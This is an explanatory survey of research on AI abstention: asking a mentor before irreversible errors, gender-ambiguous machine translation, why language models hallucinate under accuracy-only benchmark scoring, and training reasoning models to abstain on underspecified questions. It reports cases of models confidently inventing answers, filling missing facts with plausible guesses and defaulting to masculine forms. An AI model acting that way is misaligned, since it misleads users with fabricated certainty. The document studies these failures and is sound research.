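This guarantee requires no assumption about which rule is correct, but it requires an accurate forecast. The system can also be far too cautious. If every input carries a date, all future inputs differ from the training data and the system will almost always abort. Trusting the classifier at random one time in five on a suspicious input is also odd, although it is the best policy against the worst case.

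### Asking for help before an irreversible error

The errors discussed so far do limited harm, but some errors can't be undone. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives the example of an agent choosing between two untried actions, one of which leads permanently to "heaven" and the other to "hell". If the agent can learn only by trying them, it has no way to choose safely.

Most theories of learning allow many mistakes, provided that the average loss from them falls to zero. That standard is too weak when a single mistake can't be undone. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore judge an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step.

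Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. It aims to be almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. To reuse earlier advice, it needs an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's choice. If L is 0.01, following advice from a situation 0.1 units away lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001.

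Plaut and colleagues prove that if local generalization is the only assumption, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They then prove that if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class simple enough to learn when mistakes are recoverable, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over the whole period and its rate of asking both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

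When no mentor is available, an agent may still have a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Plaut describes an algorithm he developed with Liaw that starts with situations close to its training data and cautiously explores further out. Over time, its average reward approaches that of the best possible policy. This guarantee requires rewards to change gradually with distance from the training data, and situations to be drawn independently from one distribution.

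Plaut acknowledges that the theory of asking for help assumes perfect measurements of similarity, which is unrealistic. He and his co-workers tested practical detectors in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right wall. They then used several detectors to determine when a mentor should take over.

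Asking the mentor for help whenever the agent's top action probability was low worked fairly well, as did asking at random moments during play. Ensembles and a more elaborate out-of-distribution detector did no better than choosing levels at random for the mentor to play. Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those in standard detection tests. Random asking also had an advantage it would lose in a more dangerous setting, because the agent could run to the wall and waste time without harm before the mentor took over.

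## Translating without guessing the gender

If a translation program refused to translate "O bir doktor", it would avoid a wrong pronoun, but it would also withhold the information that somebody is a doctor. Refusals would be frequent, too. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) estimated that about 10% of the Turkish queries sent to Google Translate could have either a masculine or a feminine translation.

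Since only the gender is in doubt, the system can abstain on the gender alone and translate everything else. It can show both forms, use neutral wording or ask the user. These options usually inconvenience the user less than a refusal to translate, so under Chow's rule the system has less reason to guess.

### Google's first system

In December 2018, Google Translate began to answer "o bir doktor" with both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, announced the feature for phrases and sentences from Turkish into English, and for single words such as "surgeon" from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. For Turkish sentences, the system worked in three steps:

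1. Detect a gender-neutral query. A list of pronouns isn't enough for this, because Turkish often leaves the pronoun out. "Biliyor mu?" has no pronoun and can mean "Does he know?" or "Does she know?" Google trained a neural network on thousands of Turkish examples that people had rated as gender-neutral or not.
2. Generate each form. Engineers divided the training translations into those with masculine words, those with feminine words and those with neither. A marker at the start of the source sentence then told the translation model which gender to produce. Without a marker, it produced its default translation.
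3. Check the pair. The feminine version had to be feminine, the masculine version had to be masculine, and the two had to be identical in every other respect. If a pair failed, the user saw only the default translation.

The third check rejected many pairs. The model had learned its masculine and feminine translations from different texts, so it might write "He is a good doctor" in one version and "She is a fine doctor" in the other. The program then fell back to a single guess, even though it had detected the ambiguity.

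### Rewriting a finished translation

Google replaced this system in 2020. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports that generating the two forms separately left up to 40% of eligible queries without both. Each new source language also needed its own neutrality detector, which took a lot of labelled data to train.

The new method starts with an ordinary translation, such as "He is a doctor". If the source is gender-neutral but the translation is not, a second model rewrites the translation in the other gender. A final check confirms that nothing else has changed. Because the second model only has to change the gender of a finished sentence, the two versions are much less likely to differ in other ways.

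To train the rewriter, Google took a large collection of English text and swapped the gendered pronouns. Because "her" becomes "him" in "I met her" but "his" in "I read her book", the program generated every candidate, and a language model picked the most plausible one. After training on millions of pairs of original and swapped sentences, the rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

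The rewriter needs only English text, so it can be used with many source languages. If the source language has no gendered pronouns, a "he" or "she" in the English output suggests that the translation model has added a gender, so no separate detector is needed. This sign can mislead, since "she" is correct in a Turkish sentence about someone's mother. Google used the method for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, and for a new version of the Turkish system. Its English-to-Spanish feature, launched at the same time, still used the three-step approach. Spanish is harder to rewrite because a change of gender can affect articles, nouns and adjectives as well as pronouns.

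### What Google's figures measure

Google evaluated the new system by its "bias reduction". A translation counts as biased if it makes a gender choice that the source does not specify. If the share of such translations was b₁ under the original system and is b₂ under the new one, then

bias reduction = (b₁ − b₂) / b₁

A fall from 90% to 45%, for example, is a bias reduction of 50%. For Turkish, the bias reduction was 60% with the three-step system and 95% with rewriting. It was at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian.

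Suppose a translation system with neither feature guesses the gender in all of 1,000 ambiguous Turkish queries. The three-step system, which Johnson says could miss 40% of such queries, would still guess in 400, and the rewriting system would guess in 50.

Google also reports precision, which, unlike bias reduction, falls when the system shows two forms unnecessarily. Precision averaged 97%, meaning that 97% of the pairs displayed were appropriate. If 1,000 of 10,000 Turkish queries are ambiguous, the system would show about 950 appropriate pairs and 29 unnecessary ones. An unstated gender therefore seems easier to detect than many of the unfamiliar inputs in the OOD tests, at least in short queries.

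These are Google's own figures from 2020, and Johnson doesn't describe the test sentences. He lists whole documents as future work. In Zahraei and Emami's 2025 test, Google Translate still usually wrote "he" when the gender was unspecified. Its translations may also depend on how people access it. For *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) used Google Translate through a spreadsheet and noticed that some translations differed from those on the website.

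### What the main services offer

There is little evidence about current products. In a paper for the European Association for Machine Translation's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026), Měchura writes that Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have all introduced features for rewriting translations into different genders or forms of address. But some of the five may not offer a choice of gender, since the pages he cites for DeepL and Amazon concern formality, such as the choice between "tu" and "vous" in French. For Google, he cites the 2020 announcement.

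*Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) tested some popular services on English sentences with adjectives describing a person of unstated gender. Google Translate tended to offer masculine and feminine forms in Spanish but only the masculine in Icelandic, which has less training data. It never offered a neutral form. ChatGPT and Claude 3.7 used the masculine by default. They offered both forms when told to consider gender, and neutral wording only when reminded that gender is not binary.

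These are a few examples from 2025, so newer versions may behave differently. But they show that a user relying on instructions has to notice the ambiguity before asking the model to deal with it, and someone who can't read the target language may never notice.

### A separate choice for each person

Showing two translations works well when a sentence mentions one person. "The secretary was angry with the boss" mentions two, and its Spanish translation needs a gender for each. A system that offers one all-masculine and one all-feminine version leaves out the cases where the secretary and the boss have different genders.

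Each additional person of unstated gender doubles the number of combinations, so n people require 2ⁿ translations. That makes 8 for three people and 1,024 for ten. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, a paper mostly by researchers at Apple, avoid listing them all by producing one translation with a choice at each gendered phrase:

[El secretario / La secretaria] estaba [enojado / enojada] con [el jefe / la jefa]

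Three independent choices would allow eight sentences, but only four are grammatical, because "enojado" (angry) describes the secretary and must match the secretary's gender. The system links each choice to a person in the English sentence, so when the user selects "La secretaria", the adjective changes to "enojada". The output grows with the number of gendered phrases instead of doubling with each person.

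The model learns to write both forms of each phrase, separated by markers. It learns the links through attention, the part of the network that determines how strongly each output word draws on each source word. The training loss is

L = L_trans − (λ/k) Σᵢ log P(mᵢ, aᵢ)

where L_trans is the usual translation loss, k is the number of choices in the sentence and λ sets the weight of the second term. P(mᵢ, aᵢ) is the share of attention that choice i gives to the correct person. If "enojado / enojada" gives "secretary" 90% of its attention, −log P is 0.11. If it gives only 10%, −log P is 2.30.

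Ordinary translations contain only one gendered form, so Garg and colleagues built a program to add the other. It finds people of unstated gender in the English text, rewrites the translation once with all of them masculine and once with all of them feminine, and merges the two versions. The table shows how well a model trained on this data identified when to offer a choice, and how often it linked a choice to the right person.

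| Target language | Ambiguous sentences given a choice | Offers that were appropriate | Choices linked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92.0% | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| Portuguese | 94.4% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Italian | 89.4% | 93.7% | 94.6% |
| German | 87.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| French | 86.7% | 87.3% | 92.5% |
| Russian | 77.2% | 80.7% | 91.0% |

The choices themselves matched the human reference less often. In Spanish, 62% of the model's choices matched, and in Russian only 38% did. Many of the mismatches may be acceptable translations in different words. When the researchers' program only had to add the missing forms to an existing Spanish translation, 88% of its choices matched.

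Ordinary translation quality stayed the same in German and Spanish. In the other four languages, it fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. A product could therefore offer these choices with little loss of quality in its other translations.

Marking each person reduces clutter but doesn't remove it. A long report may mention dozens of people, and a reader who only wants the gist won't want to set a gender for each one and may not know their genders anyway. Still, the marks show where the source doesn't specify a gender, which a guess would hide.

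### Asking the user

Fairslator, a web-based tool by Měchura, asks the user about the people in the text instead of showing alternative translations. It works as an add-on to any machine translator. Měchura designed it mainly for users who know the source language but not the target language well enough to correct a biased translation. Such users may not understand a choice between "lékař" and "lékařka", the Czech words for a male and a female doctor, but they can easily answer "Is the doctor a man or a woman?"

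The tool compares the source with its translation and looks for three kinds of people: the speaker, the listener and anyone else mentioned. Měchura's example is "I would like to ask whether this is your new doctor." One Czech translation uses verb and noun forms that make the speaker a woman and the doctor a man, and a word for "your" that addresses the listener as one person and informally. The English specifies none of this. Fairslator can then ask:

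- Who is saying it? (a man or a woman)
- Who are you saying it to? (one person addressed informally, one person addressed formally, or several people)
- Who is the person identified as "doctor"? (a man or a woman)

The user only has to answer three questions to choose among 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 readings. Fairslator then changes the affected words, including any verbs and adjectives that have to agree.

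Asking the user works best when they wrote the text or know the people in it. A person reading a stranger's letter may not know the answer. A long text could also require many questions, although one answer can settle every later mention of the same person. Fairslator can apply an answer across several sentences only if the speaker and listener stay the same. In a dialogue such as "How are you? Very well, and you?", it wrongly treats both uses of "you" as the same person. It also cannot handle a text where the speaker uses both "I" and "we".

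In EAMT's 2026 proceedings, Měchura calls the current version a proof of concept. It translates from English into German, French, Czech and Irish. The University of Vienna is supporting a new open-source version, which will prepare the rewritten translations in advance so that a professional editor can accept or reject each with one click. Neither of Měchura's papers measures how many ambiguities the tool finds or how often users answer its questions, so its advantages over the other methods are still mostly inferred from its design.

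### Neutral wording

A printed leaflet or film subtitle has to use one wording, and nobody can ask every reader a question. A neutral translation suits these cases because it leaves the gender open, as the source does. For example, the usual Italian translation of "pensioners" is "i pensionati", which is grammatically masculine. A neutral version is "le persone pensionate" (pensioned people), where the feminine ending agrees with "persone" and doesn't indicate anyone's gender.

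Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, created the mGeNTE dataset to test whether systems can do this. It has 1,500 English sentences for each of four target languages (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek), mostly from European Parliament debates. Half the sentences don't specify gender and should get a neutral translation, while the rest do and should get a gendered one. Each sentence comes with both a neutral and a gendered translation.

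The researchers tested five language models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The instructions explained the task and included four worked examples. Each model first had to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it. GPT-4o judged the translations, and its judgments matched human judgments on 92% of a sample of 1,000.

The models were good at labelling sentences and used the correct gendered forms when the English stated the gender. But they often failed to produce neutral translations, even after labelling the sentence correctly. In many combinations of model and language, fewer than half of the translations that followed a "neutral" label were neutral. Results were worst in Italian and Greek. Qwen 2.5 72B did best overall, and detailed guidelines on neutral wording helped the larger models most.

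Savoldi and colleagues estimated how much each part of the input contributed to Qwen's translations, and their results suggest why a correct label didn't help. The label "neutral" contributed about as much to translations that used a gendered form as to those that avoided one. The guidelines and worked examples of neutral wording had the most influence on the neutral translations. A system therefore has to be able to write a neutral translation as well as recognize that a sentence is ambiguous.

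### A test of 21 systems

The models in the mGeNTE test were told to write neutrally where appropriate. Dawkins and colleagues examined what systems do without that instruction, using translations from 21 systems that took part in a 2024 competition. These included commercial services, dedicated translation models and general language models. They translated from English into Icelandic, Czech and Spanish, though not every system covered all three.

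Each test sentence contains an adjective that describes the speaker or the listener. "'You're stubborn,' I said to him" shows that the stubborn person is a man, while "'I'm stubborn,' I said to him" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender. The task is easier than mGeNTE because the target languages usually have a gender-neutral synonym for the adjective. Spanish "musculoso" and "musculosa" (muscular) mark gender, but "fuerte" (strong) doesn't.

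The researchers compared how often translations were neutral when the sentence stated the gender and when it didn't, because some adjectives are neutral by chance. Even when the gender was stated, 39% of Spanish translations were neutral on average, compared with 19% in Czech and Icelandic. Those percentages alone don't show whether a system responds to ambiguity.

When the gender was open because the speaker said "I" or "you", no system's share of neutral translations changed by more than three percentage points in any language. Most systems used more masculine forms instead. For GPT-4 in Spanish, the masculine share rose from 33% to 56%, the feminine share fell from 29% to 6%, and the neutral share went from 38% to 37%. A few systems favoured the feminine, especially in Czech.

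A second set of sentences used "they" for one person, which signals more deliberately that the writer is avoiding "he" and "she". Here five systems responded, each in one language:

| Target language | System | Neutral after "he" or "she" | Neutral after "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | Claude 3.5 | 22% | 40% |
| Icelandic | Aya 23 | 30% | 38% |
| Czech | CUNI-GA | 20% | 28% |
| Czech | Online-W | 19% | 27% |
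| Czech | Unbabel-Tower | 19% | 27% |

No system responded in Spanish. The smaller increases in the table may be partly due to chance, since the test had only 176 sentences with "they". Claude's increase is too large for that, but most of it came from endings in brackets. Dawkins and colleagues count these endings as an attempt at neutrality, although they show both the masculine and feminine forms in one word.

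The two tests are consistent with each other. Translation systems from 2024 rarely used neutral wording unless asked to, and language models that were asked to did so unreliably. Neither test includes models from 2026.

### When neutral wording sounds wrong

Neutral wording can be long or stilted, particularly in languages that mark gender on many words. Dawkins and colleagues warn that forcing it can make a translation less fluent and less faithful to the source. Translators also often have no standard neutral wording to use. When three professionals neutralized the same mGeNTE sentences, their solutions were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language.

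Some languages have no widely accepted neutral form for a person. Standard Spanish and Italian have only masculine and feminine genders. Czech and Icelandic have a neuter, but speakers don't usually apply it to people. German writers can merge "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin" (teacher) into "Lehrer:in", but Měchura notes that such forms are conspicuous and not everybody likes them. A translator can often rephrase instead, as with the Italian "persone pensionate" (retired people). If every rephrasing sounds unnatural, it may be better to show both a masculine and a feminine translation.

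Familiarity may reduce the awkwardness. Decock's keynote abstract for the 2026 workshop reports that training interpreters in non-binary language significantly improved their fluency and accuracy. Those interpreters already wanted or needed to use such language, so the result doesn't predict how a general audience would react to it in a translated letter.

### People whom neither form describes

Showing both "he" and "she" leaves out non-binary people, as does asking a question whose only answers are "a man" and "a woman". Google said in 2018 that it planned to address non-binary gender later. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their system has the same gap and suggest that it could include neutral terms, given suitable data.

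Unlike "O bir doktor", an English text that uses "they" for someone known to be non-binary conveys something about the person's gender, and the translation should convey it too. A rephrasing that avoids pronouns may be accurate but still hide that the person is non-binary.

Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem studied this problem for the 2026 workshop, using Dutch subtitles for Cal, a non-binary character in the television series *Sex Education*. Human translators usually rendered "they" as "hen" or "die", two Dutch pronouns that can refer to a non-binary person. A machine translation system translated "they" as a plural all 19 times it was a subject, as though it referred to several people.

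The 77 people surveyed rated the new Dutch pronouns "die" and "hen" as significantly more acceptable than the plural. But when viewers watched a clip subtitled with one of the three versions, their ratings of the subtitles did not differ significantly between versions. Only 46 viewers remained in that comparison, in groups of 13, 23 and 10, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers recruited respondents through their own networks, and most were under 36, so the survey may overstate how widely Dutch speakers accept the new pronouns.

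Translation systems also have trouble with newer pronouns such as "xe". Lauscher and colleagues tested Google Translate, Bing and DeepL on English sentences containing such pronouns. When the systems translated the pronouns instead of copying them, they produced a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. A survey of 49 directly affected people found no consensus on what a system should do, so Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users choose. If the system saved that choice, users also wouldn't have to answer the same question about themselves for every text.

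### When the source does state the gender

The simplest way to avoid guessing would be to use neutral wording everywhere. This would require no detector, but the translation would lose information. If "She is a doctor" were translated neutrally, readers would no longer learn that the doctor is a woman. The mGeNTE translators also had to neutralize sentences that state the gender, and Savoldi and colleagues found that the results could be wordy and unnecessary.

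A translation system may need to read more than one sentence to identify a person's gender. If the first sentence of a Turkish letter contains "my sister" and the second is "O bir doktor", a program that translates one sentence at a time will treat the second as ambiguous, even though the first shows that the doctor is a woman. It may then offer two forms, ask the user a needless question or use neutral wording where "she" was justified. For longer texts, a system should check the surrounding sentences before it treats the gender as unknown.

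One argument for neutral wording everywhere, from Dawkins and colleagues, is that non-binary people will get worse translations if a system writes natural sentences about men and women but awkward ones about everyone else. This is a good reason to improve neutral wording, but not to remove a gender that the writer chose to state.

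## Why language models guess when they could say they do not know

A standard classifier has no label for "none of these". A language model always has to produce a next word, but its words can form "I don't know" or a question about a missing fact. If it guesses anyway, the cause is how developers train and score it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared language models to students who guess on hard exam questions. The revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), begins with a test in which three chatbots gave wrong answers when asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The paper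 argues that the first stage of training makes some hallucinations likely, and that later scoring rewards models for guessing.

### Errors from the first stage of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads the model to make false statements even if the text contains no errors.

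Their proof compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging one. Half of the statements to be judged are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are random picks from the set E of possible errors. Any language model can act as the judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

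writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their true share of the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss.

The factor of 2 arises because each error the judge accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, while the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|. If the judge instead rejects valid statements, a small δ means the model has spread the probability of those statements over other unlikely statements. Nearly all of these unlikely statements are errors when |E| is much larger than |V|.

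Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid and gets half the test wrong. By the formula, its writing error is then at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is consistent with the 364/365 chance that a random date is wrong.

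For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a model's error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

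Hallucination is not inevitable, since a model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. The theorem allows this because δ would be large. Later stages of training can therefore reduce hallucination by moving the model away from the patterns of its training text.

### Why guessing wins on a test

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. For example, a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Some answer always has a chance above zero, so abstaining never gives the highest average score.

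Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Outcome | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten widely used benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine generally give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates responses out of 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an abstention could score below a hallucination. The researchers argue that existing hallucination tests can't change much while the main tests reward guessing.

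### A penalty for wrong answers

The obvious repair is to subtract L points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. Solving for L gives

L = t/(1 − t)

To reward answering only above 50% confidence, a test needs a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer. The penalty rises to 3 for a 75% threshold and 9 for a 90% threshold. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model that is 70% sure loses 0.2. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t, where t is the confidence threshold. Giving t points for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentive.

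Any penalty above about 0.08 for a wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −56.2.

Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question. A model can then abstain when errors are heavily penalized and guess when they are not penalized. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower than o4-mini on the ordinary test because of its abstentions, not because it had less knowledge.

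### A test of the repair, and objections

To see whether the new scoring would encourage developers to reduce hallucination, the researchers gave four models a simple consistency check. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The table shows average SimpleQA scores without and with the check.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
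|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the check lowered every model's score, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would leave it out. With the rule stated, the check raised every score. However, the middle column overstates the benefit of the repair. Errors carry no penalty there, which makes abstaining pointless, and the researchers used a different procedure that picked the better of the two answers.

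The penalty also favoured the check when the prompt didn't mention it. GPT-5, for example, went from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule had a separate benefit, which was that GPT-5 scored 0.18 instead of 0.05 without any check. But the models did not adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. (The researchers ran these tests in February 2026, and newer models may behave differently.)

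The experiment shows which scoring rule would favour an existing fix, but not that optimizing for such scores would lead developers to produce models that hallucinate less. The claim that leaderboards help hallucination persist therefore still rests mainly on the incentive argument.

A second objection is that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model could learn to abstain only when the prompt contains a scoring rule and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. They also concede that their scoring does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912", which may be more useful than a bare date or a refusal.

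### Questions that the prompt cannot settle

A model might fail a SimpleQA question through ignorance, but the question has an answer. Other questions can't be answered as asked, however much the model knows. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and co-workers released in 2025, combines 20 datasets that contain both kinds. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, list its reasons for abstaining, shown here with invented examples:

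| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| The context lacks a necessary fact | A class has 12 girls. How many pupils does it have? |
| The user's intent is unclear | How long is the bridge? |
| The model's data are out of date | What does gold cost today? |
| The question has a false premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Nobody knows the answer | Is there life on Europa? |
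| The answer is a matter of opinion | Is jazz better than opera? |

A request to translate "O bir doktor" with a gendered pronoun would fit the first row. The question with a false premise is more like an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier, because every direct answer is wrong.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) summarizes AbstentionBench as finding that mainstream language models often fail to abstain when they should. The AbstentionBench paper's subtitle is more specific: "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions". A reasoning model is a large language model (LLM) trained further to write out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This training usually rewards correct final answers, on the assumption that every problem has one.

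Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions, which developers train to follow requests but not to produce long working, to look for the effect of this training. The models came from six families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions are school maths problems with one quantity removed. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was.

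Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining on the unanswerable questions than at answering the answerable ones. Overall, the instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused the difference.

That is plausible, but the key statistic is the gap between answering and abstaining, which would also widen if the training only improved the answers. The versions in a pair may also differ in other ways. In one pair, the reasoning model came from DeepSeek and the instruction-tuned one from Meta.

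The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a small parallel study. The people had an easier task because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write a response.

The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their working but continued anyway. Some filled the gap with a plausible number, such as a typical count of students on a campus, and calculated from that. A translation system does much the same when it writes "he" for a doctor whose gender is not stated, because most doctors in its training data are men.

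The researchers then trained four reasoning models with a reward for stopping sooner:

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the working, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that abstains correctly and first mentions the missing information in sentence 10 scores 0.63 if its working runs to 40 sentences, and 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12.

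This training raised the rate of correct abstention by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points and shortened the models' reasoning by 44%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A plain reward for being correct, with the same mix of questions, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Including unanswerable questions in the training data therefore probably caused the improvement in abstention, while the extra reward term mainly shortened the reasoning.

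### Rewarding a useful "I don't know"

Liang and colleagues wanted a model to explain what is missing as well as abstain. They started with a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and first trained it on 4,600 worked examples, some of which ended in an abstention and a clarification. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. About 30% of these questions were unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

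| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong or missing explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

On an answerable question, "I don't know" scores lower than a wrong answer. The model therefore learns to recognize questions that nobody could answer, but not to admit its own ignorance. Let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and p the chance of a right answer if it is answerable. Abstaining with the right explanation earns u − (1 − u), and answering earns (1 − u)p, so abstaining is better when

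u > (1 − u)(1 + p)

With p at 50%, the model should abstain only if u is above 60%. If the model is sure that the question has an answer, it should always guess, however unlikely the guess is to be right. This is the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticize, but here the model also faces a penalty for admitting that it does not know.

The table gives results on Abstain-Test, about 2,900 questions that Liang and colleagues drew mostly from AbstentionBench.

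| Model | Right on answerable | "I don't know" on answerable | "I don't know" on unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Abstain-R1, no fine for abstaining on answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Abstain-R1, trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% |

Abstain-R1 abstained on far more of the unanswerable questions than its starting model, and on more than the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It also explained the problem correctly on 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. Its abstention rate improved less on Abstain-QA, a benchmark it hadn't trained on, rising from 30.0% to 40.1% of unanswerable questions.

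Liang and colleagues say that the model made these gains without getting worse at answerable questions, which is true relative to the starting model. But the same method without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy, so teaching the model to abstain apparently lowered its accuracy by about 10 points.

### When a sensible reward backfires

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward closer to the one that Kalai and colleagues propose. Success gets 1, an error gets 0, and a safe fallback, such as abstaining or undoing a change to a database, gets c. Trying has a higher expected reward than the fallback only if the chance of success is above c, so c has the same role as the threshold t.

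Ordinary reinforcement learning handled this reward badly. In one experiment, a small network had to either find its way through a maze or go to an easily reached safe square, which earned 0.4. With two standard training methods, the network soon went to the safe square every time. Results depended heavily on the fallback reward, c. With one of the methods, the network almost stopped using the safe square when c was 0.1, but always used it at every tested value from 0.3 up.

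The cause is that the network learns only from what it tries. Write p_S, p_F and p_E for the probabilities of success, fallback and error. The expected reward is J = p_S + c·p_F, and in a simple three-way softmax the push toward success is

p_S(1 − J)

If the network succeeds 0.1% of the time and otherwise falls back, with c = 0.4, the push is only 0.0006. The network succeeds so rarely that it has almost no chance to learn that success earns more.

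Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

The logarithm falls steeply as p_S approaches zero. In the same situation the push is about 0.6, a thousand times stronger.

The new objective doesn't always favour the same behaviour as the original reward, though. If a model can solve a problem with probability p, where p is below c, and can choose only how often to try, the original reward favours never trying. The new objective favours trying at a rate of (1 − c)/(1 − p), which we get by setting its derivative to zero. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, the model should try 22% of the time.

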